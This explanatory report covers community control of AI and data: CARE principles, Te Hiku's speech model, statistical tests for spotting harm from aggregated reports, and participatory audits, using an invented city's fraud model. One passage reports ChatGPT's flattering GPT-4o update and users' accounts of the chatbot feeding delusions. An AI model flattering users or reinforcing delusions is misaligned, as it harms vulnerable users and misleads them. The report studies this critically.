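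None of these arrangements fully suits the city's benefit files. Claimants can't withdraw the records their claims depend on, whereas patients can withdraw health data from MIDATA and lose little. The city is also legally responsible for its files, as the hospitals are for their scans. An access committee that includes claimants is therefore the realistic choice for the main files, while a trust or cooperative would suit data that claimants give voluntarily, such as their language. Even when a record can be withdrawn, deleting it does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

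### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed the idea of collective authority over data furthest. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles that grew out of a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana. The drafters wanted them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They found that mainstream frameworks dealt adequately with data, but that Indigenous frameworks put more weight on people and purposes.

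*Collective benefit* means that Indigenous peoples should be able to use the data for their own purposes, such as evaluating public services. Under *authority to control*, their nations and communities set the rules, even for data that others hold. *Responsibility* requires those who work with the data to build respectful relationships and invest in the community's skills. *Ethics* requires that Indigenous peoples themselves assess benefits, harms and future uses.

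The principles are not law, but they have had some practical effect. Carroll and colleagues list the Research Data Alliance and the Smithsonian Institution among the early adopters. In November 2025 the engineering association IEEE published a standard for recording where data about Indigenous peoples come from and how others have used the data. Stephanie Russo Carroll chaired the group that wrote it. In its announcement, the Native Nations Institute (2025) at the University of Arizona notes that the standard covers machines and algorithms that handle data but makes people responsible for what those systems do. A developer can use such a record to find out whom to ask for permission, but the record can't force the developer to ask.

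The invented city could borrow from the CARE principles but not adopt them unchanged. Carroll and colleagues base the principles on self-determination and treat Indigenous nations as rights holders with their own political authority. The city's language minority has no government that can represent all 4,000 claimants, so the city would have to help create a body that could.

### A model that failed its community

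Community authority can bring specialists in the language and the data into an evaluation, as it does at the station Te Hiku. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station tests each new version of its speech-recognition software. Three or four engineers study the word error rate, the share of words the model gets wrong, while two or three specialists read the transcripts, and then both groups meet. Over several versions, the error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the engineers changed the model's design and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

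One version tended to drop text when a second person began to speak. The specialists built a one-hour test from radio news items that each contained a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers added training examples in which speakers alternate, and the error rate fell. But the specialists noticed that the new version no longer transcribed the speech of their own region well. People there pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh", and the new version turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

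The team refused to release the model. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the region, and Leoni and colleagues write that a lower error rate did not matter more than how the model represented them. The specialists were willing to accept another new fault, confusing the words *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical in those sentences. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English had weakened the link between the spoken "h" and the written "wh". They added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the "wh" fault, and the overall error rate fell further.

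A citywide average could hide the harm to minority claimants in the same way. Engineers who knew about the dialect could have tested for it, so the case doesn't prove that only a community can find such faults. But the specialists recognised the fault and used their authority to delay the release, even though the average was improving. They were also employees who worked with the engineers every week, a much closer contact than most panels of affected people have.

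A related Māori project is trying to transfer control of a synthetic voice from a university to three tribes. Telkom University's *Maori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that a researcher named Keegan has not publicly released the voice, which is based on a speaker named Katipa. Keegan is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes because Keegan thinks they should hold it "rather than the university". An agreement might look much like a data trust, with the tribes as trustees.

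### Plans in Malawi and the Philippines

Ragnet and colleagues at New York University hope to build community control into systems from the start. In Malawi they plan a free phone line on which people can report emergencies in their own languages, beginning with Chichewa. Software would transcribe and translate the messages for responders. Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes monthly committees, led by traditional authorities, that review the system's use and include women's leaders, youth representatives, religious leaders and educators. Communities could ask for their data to be deleted at any time, and by 2027 Malawian institutions would run the whole project. Ragnet also wants community councils to oversee model updates and deployment decisions.

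The system was not yet operating in mid-2026. On 29 June 2026 workshop participants were still choosing which emergencies it should cover, and the University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* (2026) describes what callers will be able to do "once operational". The Portulans article, from January 2026, describes much of the system in the present tense and credits it with cutting emergency response times from 72 hours to 6, but that can only be a target. The project has partners, students who have begun training to collect Chichewa recordings, and a $100,000 award for a pilot, which NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* reports. The committees' control over a running system, the right to deletion and the handover to Malawian institutions are still untested plans.

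In the Philippines, the team is working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative. Communities would use it, under the CARE framework, to control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. In the essay on the OECD's site, Ragnet calls both projects early-stage experiments and reports no community decisions made through the collaborative. Both are useful as designs, but they don't yet show whether such councils would catch or stop a harmful update.

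### Measuring harm to people who may not want to be counted

The city can't measure the harm to its language minority unless it knows who belongs to that minority, and members may have good reason not to say. A record of each person's language would let the city detect a doubled error rate, but it would also let an investigator list everyone who speaks the language. Kaminski and Malgieri recall that the US government spied on civil-rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., and quote Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, describing privacy as protection for vulnerable people who fight for equality.

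People also have more recent reasons for distrust. *How Private Individuals Maintain Privacy and Govern Their Own Health Data Cooperative* recounts how a London hospital trust gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting kidney injury, in an arrangement that broke data protection law. Indigenous people in the United States have historically had their personal data used without consent. ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025) describes a tribal repository for biomedical data intended to change who decides how the data is used. EU law allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias under certain conditions, but that doesn't oblige people to trust the city enough to answer honestly.

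The simplest approach is *voluntary disclosure*, in which the city asks claimants for their language and lets them decline. This respects their choice, but those who answer may not be representative. Suppose being wrongly investigated makes people wary, so only a tenth of the minority claimants who experienced it state their language, compared with a quarter of other minority claimants. If that gives the city 16 people from the first group and 960 from the second, it would calculate a wrongful-investigation rate of 16 in 976, or 1.6%, and conclude that the minority is wrongly investigated slightly less often than average. If anger instead made wrongly investigated claimants more likely to answer than others, the city would overestimate the rate.

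A *trusted third party*, such as a university or a data trust that claimants help to run, can keep the answers away from the investigators. Claimants tell this body their language, the city sends it scores and outcomes under code numbers, and it matches the two and returns only the rates for each group. More people may answer if they know the city will never see their names beside their language. The body must not publish figures for very small groups, because if a district has only three minority claimants and one is under investigation, neighbours may work out who it is. Fixing the model is also harder, because the supplier can't check how a new version treats each language group without the data. The third party would have to test each version itself and send back the results.

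This arrangement depends on a promise that must still hold after the next election. A later council might demand the list to look for fraud, so the agreement should state what the body may do with the data and when it must delete them. Claimants on the body's board would have the strongest motive to enforce those terms.

The city could also estimate who belongs to the minority from surnames or addresses, without asking anyone. Suppose the method correctly identifies 80% of the minority, or 3,200 people, and wrongly adds 5% of the others, or 4,800. Only 40% of the 8,000 people in the estimated minority then belong to it. Their combined rate of wrongful investigation is about 2.8%, against 1.9% for everyone else. The minority's true rate is 4%, so the gap appears less than half as large as it is. A statistician who knows the method's error rates can calculate the true figure, but only if those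 errors are unrelated to who gets investigated. That condition fails if surnames affect the fraud model's output, because minority claimants whose names the method misses will also have had fewer wrongful investigations than other minority claimants.

Estimation also takes away the choice that voluntary disclosure protects. A claimant who deliberately left their language off a government form still ends up with a possibly wrong guess about it in a government file. The harm may be small in a rough first check if the analyst deletes the guesses and keeps only the totals, but keeping the guesses permanently in the records would be hard to defend.

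The third party seems the best option for the invented city, along with a short survey by community organisations to find out whether the people who decline differ from those who answer. Before the measurement starts, the city should ask members of the minority whether they want it at all. The result will concern all 4,000 of them, including those who refused to take part, and a headline that the city investigates them twice as often could lead readers to suspect that they commit more fraud.

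### Speed, cost and capture

Shared control takes time. INSIGHT's board planned to meet once a quarter, so a request could wait three months. If the supplier retrained the city's fraud model every month and the city's committee met quarterly, two or three new versions would score claimants before the committee discussed any of them. Ragnet argues that organisations should separate urgent decisions from those that only seem urgent to engineers. The Malawi plan, for instance, gives authorised responders rapid access to essential data in an emergency. The city's committee could set rules in advance about which data may be used for retraining and review only exceptions. The Open Data Institute similarly expected that INSIGHT's board would come to meet only about new or contentious requests.

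The cost varies with the setting. In Malawi, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical budget for developing an AI system, according to Ragnet's essay. Ragnet regards this as an investment that lowers the risk of people rejecting the system, which is plausible, but the essay gives no figures for what such failures cost. A committee in one city would be much cheaper. Paying ten members 100 euros a day for four one-day meetings a year would cost 4,000 euros, plus interpreters, training and staff. Sustaining the funding is harder, because the expense continues for as long as the system runs. Ragnet warns that a project can work well for two years and then collapse when a short grant ends, and wants organisations to treat governance as a normal running cost.

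Collective control can also become control by a few leaders. Ragnet acknowledges that gender, age and ethnicity affect who takes part and whose opinion counts, but argues that a commons at least makes these differences visible. That argument is weak unless someone can act on what they see. In Malawi, traditional authorities would lead the committees, while the phone line is supposed to take reports of corruption, land disputes and violence against women. Some of those reports could concern the leaders or their relatives. The plan is to remove personal information automatically, but people in a small village may recognise a caller from the story alone.

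Official consultation also faces the problem of who speaks for affected people. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines documents from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a predictive tool in child welfare, and argues that the county's "community engagement" treated service providers as the community. The outside stakeholders in the county's evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Giving up on collective control would therefore not solve this problem.

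Elections, fixed terms and published minutes make capture harder. An individual right to refuse, like the one MIDATA's account holders have, also makes it harder, because leaders can't commit the data of members who object. This protection is weaker when the data describe a whole group. If most of the city's minority claimants let a researcher study how their language relates to fraud scores, the findings will also affect the few who refused.

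## Reports from individuals and how they become evidence

Access to the city's records helps only when somebody suspects a fault and knows where to look for it. Claimants can raise such suspicions through *individual reports*, each one person's account of a harmful or wrong interaction with a particular system. For example, a claimant might report that the city investigated them because they had misread a question on a badly translated form. One such report shows that something went wrong once. It is harder to work out what two hundred reports show about the system when most of the people it harmed have not reported anything.

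### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, call their scheme of reporting, aggregation and action *aggregated individual reporting*. Each report concerns one *evaluated system*, such as a chatbot, a product that a hospital has bought or a scoring model that several banks share. The choice of system determines the *affected population*, whose members may report. The scheme's administrator can limit this population to users, or extend it to their relatives and to people who never use the system.

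The city could base its actions on the results, for instance by promising to open an investigation whenever a language group files far more reports than its size would explain. If it promises this before any reports arrive, managers will find it harder to explain away an awkward pattern.

Much depends on who administers the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the model, can quickly gather more data and can repair the fault, but it can also define the scheme narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. A client, such as a hospital or the city, can change how its staff use the product and put pressure on the supplier. An outside body can rely only on publicity and lawsuits, and it may run out of money, since many outside projects depend on foundation grants. The best arrangement for the city might be a combination in which a charity collects the reports and the city commits in advance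 to answering them.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system when they revised their proposal in June 2026. The evidence therefore comes from other fields and from cases that include only some parts of such a scheme.

### Vaccine reports, financial complaints and news stories

The closest existing model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. Patients may report a suspected side effect, while manufacturers and health professionals must report certain ones. Analysts check whether a side effect is reported unusually often for a particular vaccine. A single report of heart trouble proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. An excess of such reports leads to further research and sometimes to new advice.

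The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, has treated complaints differently. It forwards each one to the company concerned, which has to respond. This can solve one customer's problem without anyone asking how many others have it, and nobody has had to act when a pattern appeared. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from the complaint database, although academics who analysed the complaints together had found worrying trends. Their judgement may be too harsh, since Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, reports that the complaints helped federal investigators and regulators to spot problems, and describes using them repeatedly as a journalist.

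In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts, so outsiders can now do less of this work. The agency said the accounts were unverified and gave only one side, which is true of almost any reporting scheme. VAERS also collects unverified accounts, so its analysts treat an excess of reports as a reason to investigate.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly about events in the news, and the OECD's incident monitor collects news headlines from around the world. Both cover any AI system, so a reader can count events by type or severity but can't learn how often a particular system fails. One entry concerns New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. Fraud letters to individual claimants would rarely make the news, even if a hundred people received them.

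### Doctors' reports about a medical scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that doctors in a large US hospital system left in one such product. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Software grouped similar comments, and the researchers removed the groups unrelated to safety, such as requests for new features.

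Of the 390 comments that remained, 72 concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for changing a dose gradually. Another 37 were about confusion over who had said what or who was in the room. A hospital can act on such findings by telling doctors to check every dose and asking the supplier for a fix. But it can't calculate an error rate from them, because only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote comments, and errors that doctors corrected without commenting don't appear in the data.

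A few people can also skew the overall results. One group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented very often, so it may not mean that the scribe handles that speciality badly. The most active doctor submitted 151 comments, while 415 doctors submitted none. Patients, who may take the wrong dose if nobody corrects the notes, did not take part in this reporting.

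### What ChatGPT's users posted

OpenAI acted quickly on the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 without any formal reporting scheme. Its launch process had not included a test for flattery. After the launch, users posted examples on Twitter, where likes and reposts made the problem look widespread. Dai and colleagues suggest that this served as a crude form of aggregation. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the launch, before rolling back the update. It later promised to let such behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

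At about the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have fed "spiritual delusions". Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. The obvious explanation is that the crises developed over weeks of use, so restoring an earlier model would not have solved the problem. The researchers speculate that the format also mattered, because long personal stories on Reddit looked less like evidence of a pattern than many similar posts on Twitter did.

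Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that systematic reading of Reddit could have revealed the wider trend earlier. They collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote on the site's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few features from a larger set, to find 128 recurring features. They dropped 42 that were too general, too rare or off-topic, and used a language model to label the posts with the remaining 86. They then fitted a line to each feature's frequency, allowing the line to bend only on the dates of twelve major releases.

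The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began rising faster when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. The researchers also simulated an automatic monitor that checked posts as they arrived, and it would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

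That date depends on some favourable choices. Someone had to choose therapy as a topic to monitor, which is easier in hindsight. The monitor also had to use features learned from posts up to April 2024, because those learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never produced an alert. Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more educated and more often male than the population, and they write about what they think is worth posting. The researchers therefore do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, or that the percentages describe ChatGPT's users in general.

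Posts may still be a better guide than usage records to what matters to people. OpenAI's economists classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30% of the complaints that researchers examined involved emotional engagement.

### Comparing reports with the population

If a group files more reports than its size would suggest, the system may be harming it more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the population that the system affects. The ratio has two components:

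share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative reporting rate

The *relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The *relative reporting rate* is the number of reports per case of harm in the group, divided by the same ratio for the whole population.

In the invented city, the language minority makes up 4% of claimants but 8% of those wrongly investigated, so its relative risk is 2. If one in ten wrongly investigated people reports, whatever their language, the charity receives 200 reports a year, 16 of them from the minority. That is 8% of the reports, twice the minority's share of claimants, so the ratio correctly matches the relative risk.

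Now suppose the minority reports at half the average rate. Only 8 of the 200 reports, or 4%, come from the group, which is the same as its share of claimants. The reports no longer reveal the harm, even though it hasn't changed. This is plausible, because someone who struggled with a badly translated benefit form will probably struggle with a report form too. Conversely, a group with average risk but an active union might report twice as often as others and appear to be at higher risk.

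The administrator can't tell from reports alone whether a group is harmed more often or just reports harm more often, so they have to assume something about reporting. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of harm. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its relative risk must then be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. This adjustment helps the administrator avoid mistaking a high reporting rate for a high rate of harm, but it doesn't help a group that reports too little.

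The test can also be used to estimate the actual rate of harm, but only with stronger assumptions. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group that reports at 1.5 times the population's average rate. They suppose that unharmed members file mistaken reports at the average rate and that harmed members report at twice that rate. At least half the group must then have been harmed to produce the overall rate of 1.5. An administrator would rarely know these reporting rates, so the result is more useful for judging how serious an alarm could be than for measuring harm.

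### Testing as the reports arrive

The charity would like to check the figures after every report so that it notices a fault early. If it repeats an ordinary significance test with a 10% chance of a false alarm, each check adds another chance of error, and sooner or later the test will flag a group that has no excess. *Sequential tests* require stronger evidence to make up for this, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%, however long the scheme runs.

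Watching many groups creates a similar problem, since one may stand out by chance. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error level by the number of groups. With ten groups and a 10% error level, the level for each group is 1%.

They tried two algorithms. The simpler one, a *sequential Z-test*, counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count reaches this threshold:

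t × β × p + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(G × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

Here t is the number of reports so far, p the group's share of the population, G the number of groups and α the error level. The factor β is the degree of over-representation the administrator will tolerate. The first term is the average count for a group over-represented by exactly that factor, and the second is a margin for chance variation.

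C measures how much a single report can vary, and it can be set in two ways. The *finite-sample* version sets C at 1/2, its largest possible value, and its guarantee holds for any number of reports. The *asymptotic* version sets C at √(βp(1 − βp)), which is much lower for a small group, so it raises alarms earlier. Its guarantee holds strictly only as the number of reports grows without limit. To avoid early alarms caused by chance, the researchers allowed no alarms from this version before the 25th report in one experiment and the 50th in another.

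The second algorithm is a *betting-style test*. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented beyond β. Each report from the group increases the capital and every other report reduces it, by amounts that depend on the stake, which the algorithm adjusts based on earlier reports. If the assumption is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With ten groups and an overall error level of 10%, the error level for each group is 1%, so the alarm goes off at 100. The test's guarantee holds for any number of reports, and it usually needs fewer reports than the finite-sample Z-test.

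### Heart inflammation and refused mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and entered the reports in the order they arrived. The table shows when each test would have raised an alarm in 2021 with β set at 2.

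| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys and men aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting-style test | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |

The alarm for the younger group came later, partly because 12- to 15-year-olds could get the vaccine only from May. With β at 3, the first alarms came between 30 March and 20 April, after 70 to 111 reports. That is few reports for a finding that took researchers much longer. But the test only searched for groups, and people had to choose myocarditis as the outcome to test, which they knew about from the doctors' cases. The excess among young men was also very large, and VAERS benefits from professionals who must report by law.

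Mortgages were a harder test. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applications to three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so they simulated them in several ways. In one version, every refused applicant reported. In another, 90% of those with healthy finances reported but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. A third reversed these rates.

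When everyone reported and β was 1.2, the first alarm came after an average of 69 reports with the asymptotic test, 519 with the betting-style test and 1,546 with the finite-sample test. Raising β to 1.8 increased the averages for the asymptotic and betting-style tests to 2,703 and 9,977, and the finite-sample test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in 24 of 100 runs. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which doesn't invalidate the test.

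Most alarms pointed to groups that had suffered more, and the first group flagged typically had a relative risk between 1.5 and 2. The asymptotic test was an exception at a β of 1.6, when applicants with poor finances reported most. The first groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so an official who acted on those alarms would have investigated lenders over a very small disparity. Under the same conditions, the first groups flagged by the betting-style test averaged 1.71, but that test needed 1,688 reports instead of 271. Dai and colleagues regard the betting-style test as the best compromise between speed and confidence.

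### How many reports the city would need

Suppose the charity watches ten groups with a 10% error level and sets β at 1.25. For the minority, p is 0.04, so the first term of the threshold is 5% of all reports. If reporting rates are equal, the group files 8%. The difference, 3% of all reports, has to grow larger than the margin for chance.

The finite-sample version takes about 5,720 reports to raise the alarm. By then the charity would expect 458 reports from the minority, which equals the threshold of 286 plus a margin of 172. The asymptotic version takes about 1,050 reports, with 84 expected from the minority and a threshold of 52.5 plus a margin of 31.5. Either alarm could come somewhat earlier or later by chance. The table compares this case with less favourable ones, all with a relative risk of 2.

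| Group | Finite-sample Z-test | Asymptotic Z-test |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of claimants, average reporting rate | 5,720 | 1,050 |
| 4% of claimants, three quarters of the average rate | 53,600 | 9,900 |
| 4% of claimants, half the average rate | No alarm, except by chance | No alarm, except by chance |
| 1% of claimants, average reporting rate | 96,000 | 4,500 |

The city wrongly investigates only 2,000 people a year. Even if they all reported, the finite-sample version would take almost three years. If one in ten reported, it would take more than 28 years, and the asymptotic version would take just over five. At the same one-in-ten rate, a betting-style test that used the best possible stake from the start would need about 570 reports on average, which would take nearly three years to collect. The real algorithm would take longer because it has to find that stake.

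Harm to small groups is hard to detect because the margin for chance shrinks more slowly than their share of the reports. A group of 1,000 claimants with double the average risk suffers 40 wrongful investigations a year. If a tenth of those are reported, four reports are too few to prove the higher risk with any statistical method. The number of groups monitored matters much less than their size. Monitoring a hundred groups instead of ten would raise the finite-sample figure from 5,720 to about 7,070.

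Pooling reports could help if many cities used the same model. A hundred cities like this one would produce 20,000 reports a year at the same reporting rate, enough for the finite-sample version to raise an alarm in under four months. But pooling works only for faults that the cities share, and a bad translation in one city would go unnoticed among the other cities' reports.

For a single city, the content of the reports is more useful than their number. If 12 of the 16 yearly reports from the minority mention the same question on the form, the charity can ask the city to compare its investigations of people who ticked each box. The city's records, if they include people's language, can establish the gap far sooner than the reports could. The statistical test is more useful to an outside body that administers a large scheme and has no access to the records.

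### False and coordinated reports

With so few reports, a small campaign could mislead the charity. Suppose another group, also 4% of claimants, has an average risk and files 8 of the 200 reports. If someone adds 12 false reports in its name, the group will account for 20 of 212, or 9.4%, and look worse off than the language minority. Twenty false reports would be enough for the asymptotic test to flag the group. A campaign could also hide harm. If 200 false reports arrived from the majority, the language minority's 16 would make up only 4% of the total, which matches its share of claimants.

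Honest reports can also arrive together. An advice centre might help thirty clients report in one week, and all thirty could be right. The tests, as Dai and colleagues present them, assume that reports arrive independently, so the charity should note when one organisation has helped with many of them. It shouldn't discard those reports, because some claimants will never report without help.

The CFPB has faced this problem on a large scale. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. Complaints about credit reporting alone rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). The agency blamed credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records,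 and social media influencers. The three big credit bureaus also blame AI bots. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* describes attempts to use the portal to remove accurate but unfavourable records.

Consumer advocates dispute this. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to tell it from genuine complaints. The growth in complaints doesn't show who is right, because easier filing, more errors in credit records and organised abuse would all increase the number. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the complaints.

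The law firm Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) describes the CFPB's remedies, which include two-step login, a requirement to disclose third parties who help with a complaint, and a plan to check addresses. The CFPB also limited the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, one lawyer calls the volume of duplicate complaints overwhelming, while the head of a debt collection agency predicts that extra login steps "will absolutely deter legitimate" complaints.

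Both could be right. In the city example, suppose a login step deters a quarter of the minority's reports and almost none of other people's. The minority would then file 12 of 196 reports a year, or 6.1%, and the asymptotic test would need about 7,800 reports instead of 1,050. A limit on reports per internet address would especially harm claimants who report from a library or an advice centre.

Alternatively, the city could print a random single-use code on every investigation letter. The charity could check that a code was genuine and accept one report per code, without asking for a name. This wouldn't stop a claimant from lying about what happened or which group they belonged to, but filing two hundred reports would require two hundred letters. The charity could ask a sample of the people who filed reports to show their papers before it acted on a pattern. It shouldn't rely on the city's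 label for the case, since an investigator may have recorded an honest mistake as fraud.

### People who stay silent

A claimant may reasonably fear that a complaint will bring another investigation or a delayed payment. This fear is enough to keep people quiet, even if the city never retaliates. It will be stronger in groups that have had bad experiences with officials, and those may be the groups that the system harms most. If fear halves the minority's reporting rate, the excess almost disappears from the figures, and the city could take the smaller number of reports as good news.

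Promises of confidentiality are weak if the benefits office receives the reports. The printed codes could be handled so that only the city knows who was sent each code and only the charity knows which codes were used. Advisers could also report on behalf of clients who didn't want to write anything down. The city should prohibit investigators from using a report as a reason to open a case, and an auditor could later check whether people who had reported faced more investigations than similar people who hadn't. That check would need names, so among people who had reported, it could include only those who agreed to it.

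The charity can't contact an anonymous reporter to ask for details or tell them what their report led to, but it could let people use their code to collect replies. Someone who has described their case in detail may still be recognisable to their own caseworker, so the charity should pass on patterns and keep individual stories private unless the claimant agrees to share them.

People who don't know that a system judged them are harder to reach. A claimant who gets a letter from an investigator may assume that a neighbour informed on them. Someone whose payment arrives three weeks late because of a high score may see nothing unusual. The refused mortgage applicants in Dai and colleagues' experiment would at least have known about the refusal, but not that applicants with similar finances had got loans.

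The city could state in every investigation letter that software had scored the claim and explain, in the languages claimants speak, how to report a problem. People should only have to describe what happened to them on the report form, and evaluators should determine the cause. "My money stopped in March and nobody told me why" is a useful report even if its writer has never heard of the model. The city could also send a short notice to all 100,000 claimants once a year to reach those who received no letter.

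Better publicity changes who reports, and the administrator has to allow for that. If the charity announces that one language group seems to suffer most, more people from that group will come forward, and their share of the reports will rise even if the harm stays the same. The charity could record the date of each announcement and restart the count from that date. It could also phone a random sample of investigated claimants and ask whether they had a problem and whether they reported it, to estimate each group's reporting rate. With 160 wrongful investigations a year in the minority, it could try to call every claimant affected.

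## Audits and tests carried out by affected people

If 12 of the 16 reports from the invented city's language minority mention the same question on the benefit form, the charity has a suspicion worth testing. In a *participatory audit*, affected people help to choose what to test, run the tests or judge the outputs. Auditors look for cases instead of waiting for reports, including cases where nothing went wrong. Without those cases, the charity can't tell whether the question leads to investigations or whether people mention it only because they find it annoying.

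Developers rarely involve people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it, such as benefit claimants. In a survey reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of AI practitioners said their system affected such people, but only 11% had involved them. When practitioners did bring in outsiders, they mostly asked them to try prototypes or test usability.

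### How end-user audits began

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically for previews. A student posted a series of test images, and the software repeatedly showed only the parts with white faces, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts. Twitter had already done an internal audit for bias. In 2021 the company invited users to look for further harmful biases in the cropping software, a challenge that *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes as Twitter's first "algorithmic bias bounty". Some other audits started by users led large technology companies to change or drop an algorithm, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). These are the successes people remember, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts work.

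Testing software on a handful of photos can expose a fault without showing how the software treats millions of others. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way for people without technical training to examine a whole system. Its tool, IndieLabel, tests Perspective API, widely used software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Checking Perspective API by hand would mean labelling thousands of comments.

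With IndieLabel, the auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool then predicts how that person would rate every other comment in a large dataset. It does this by comparing their answers with the ratings that many other people gave when the software's developers collected training data. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) reports that this step takes about 30 seconds. The auditor next picks a topic, such as a string of related insults, and sees where the software's scores differ from their own predicted ratings. They select examples, explain what is wrong with them and produce a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

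Seventeen people tried the tool and found problems that experts' audits had already identified, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, the software missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. The evidence has two weaknesses. Much of the disagreement is between the software and a prediction of the auditor's opinion, so the auditor has to read the comments before reporting them. Also, a disagreement between the software and one person counts as an error only if that person's judgement should prevail.

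### From a suspicion to a finding

The auditors first choose a harm, which requires no access to the system. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two AI tools. NHS Scotland uses one of them, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other is a prototype that analyses young children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers.

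In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) report that the participants easily identified possible problems, including some missing from current lists of AI harms. But the participants felt daunted by measuring the problems, and they welcomed step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms. In the city, claimants could choose the harm and a statistician could help them measure it.

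Next, the auditors need a hypothesis that the evidence could disprove. Suppose question 14 on the form asks whether anyone else lives in the claimant's home, but the translation could also mean "Does anyone visit you?" The auditors could hypothesize that minority claimants who live alone answer yes by mistake, and that this answer leads to wrongful investigations. A general claim like "The system is unfair to us" may be true, but it is too vague for the auditors to know what to count.

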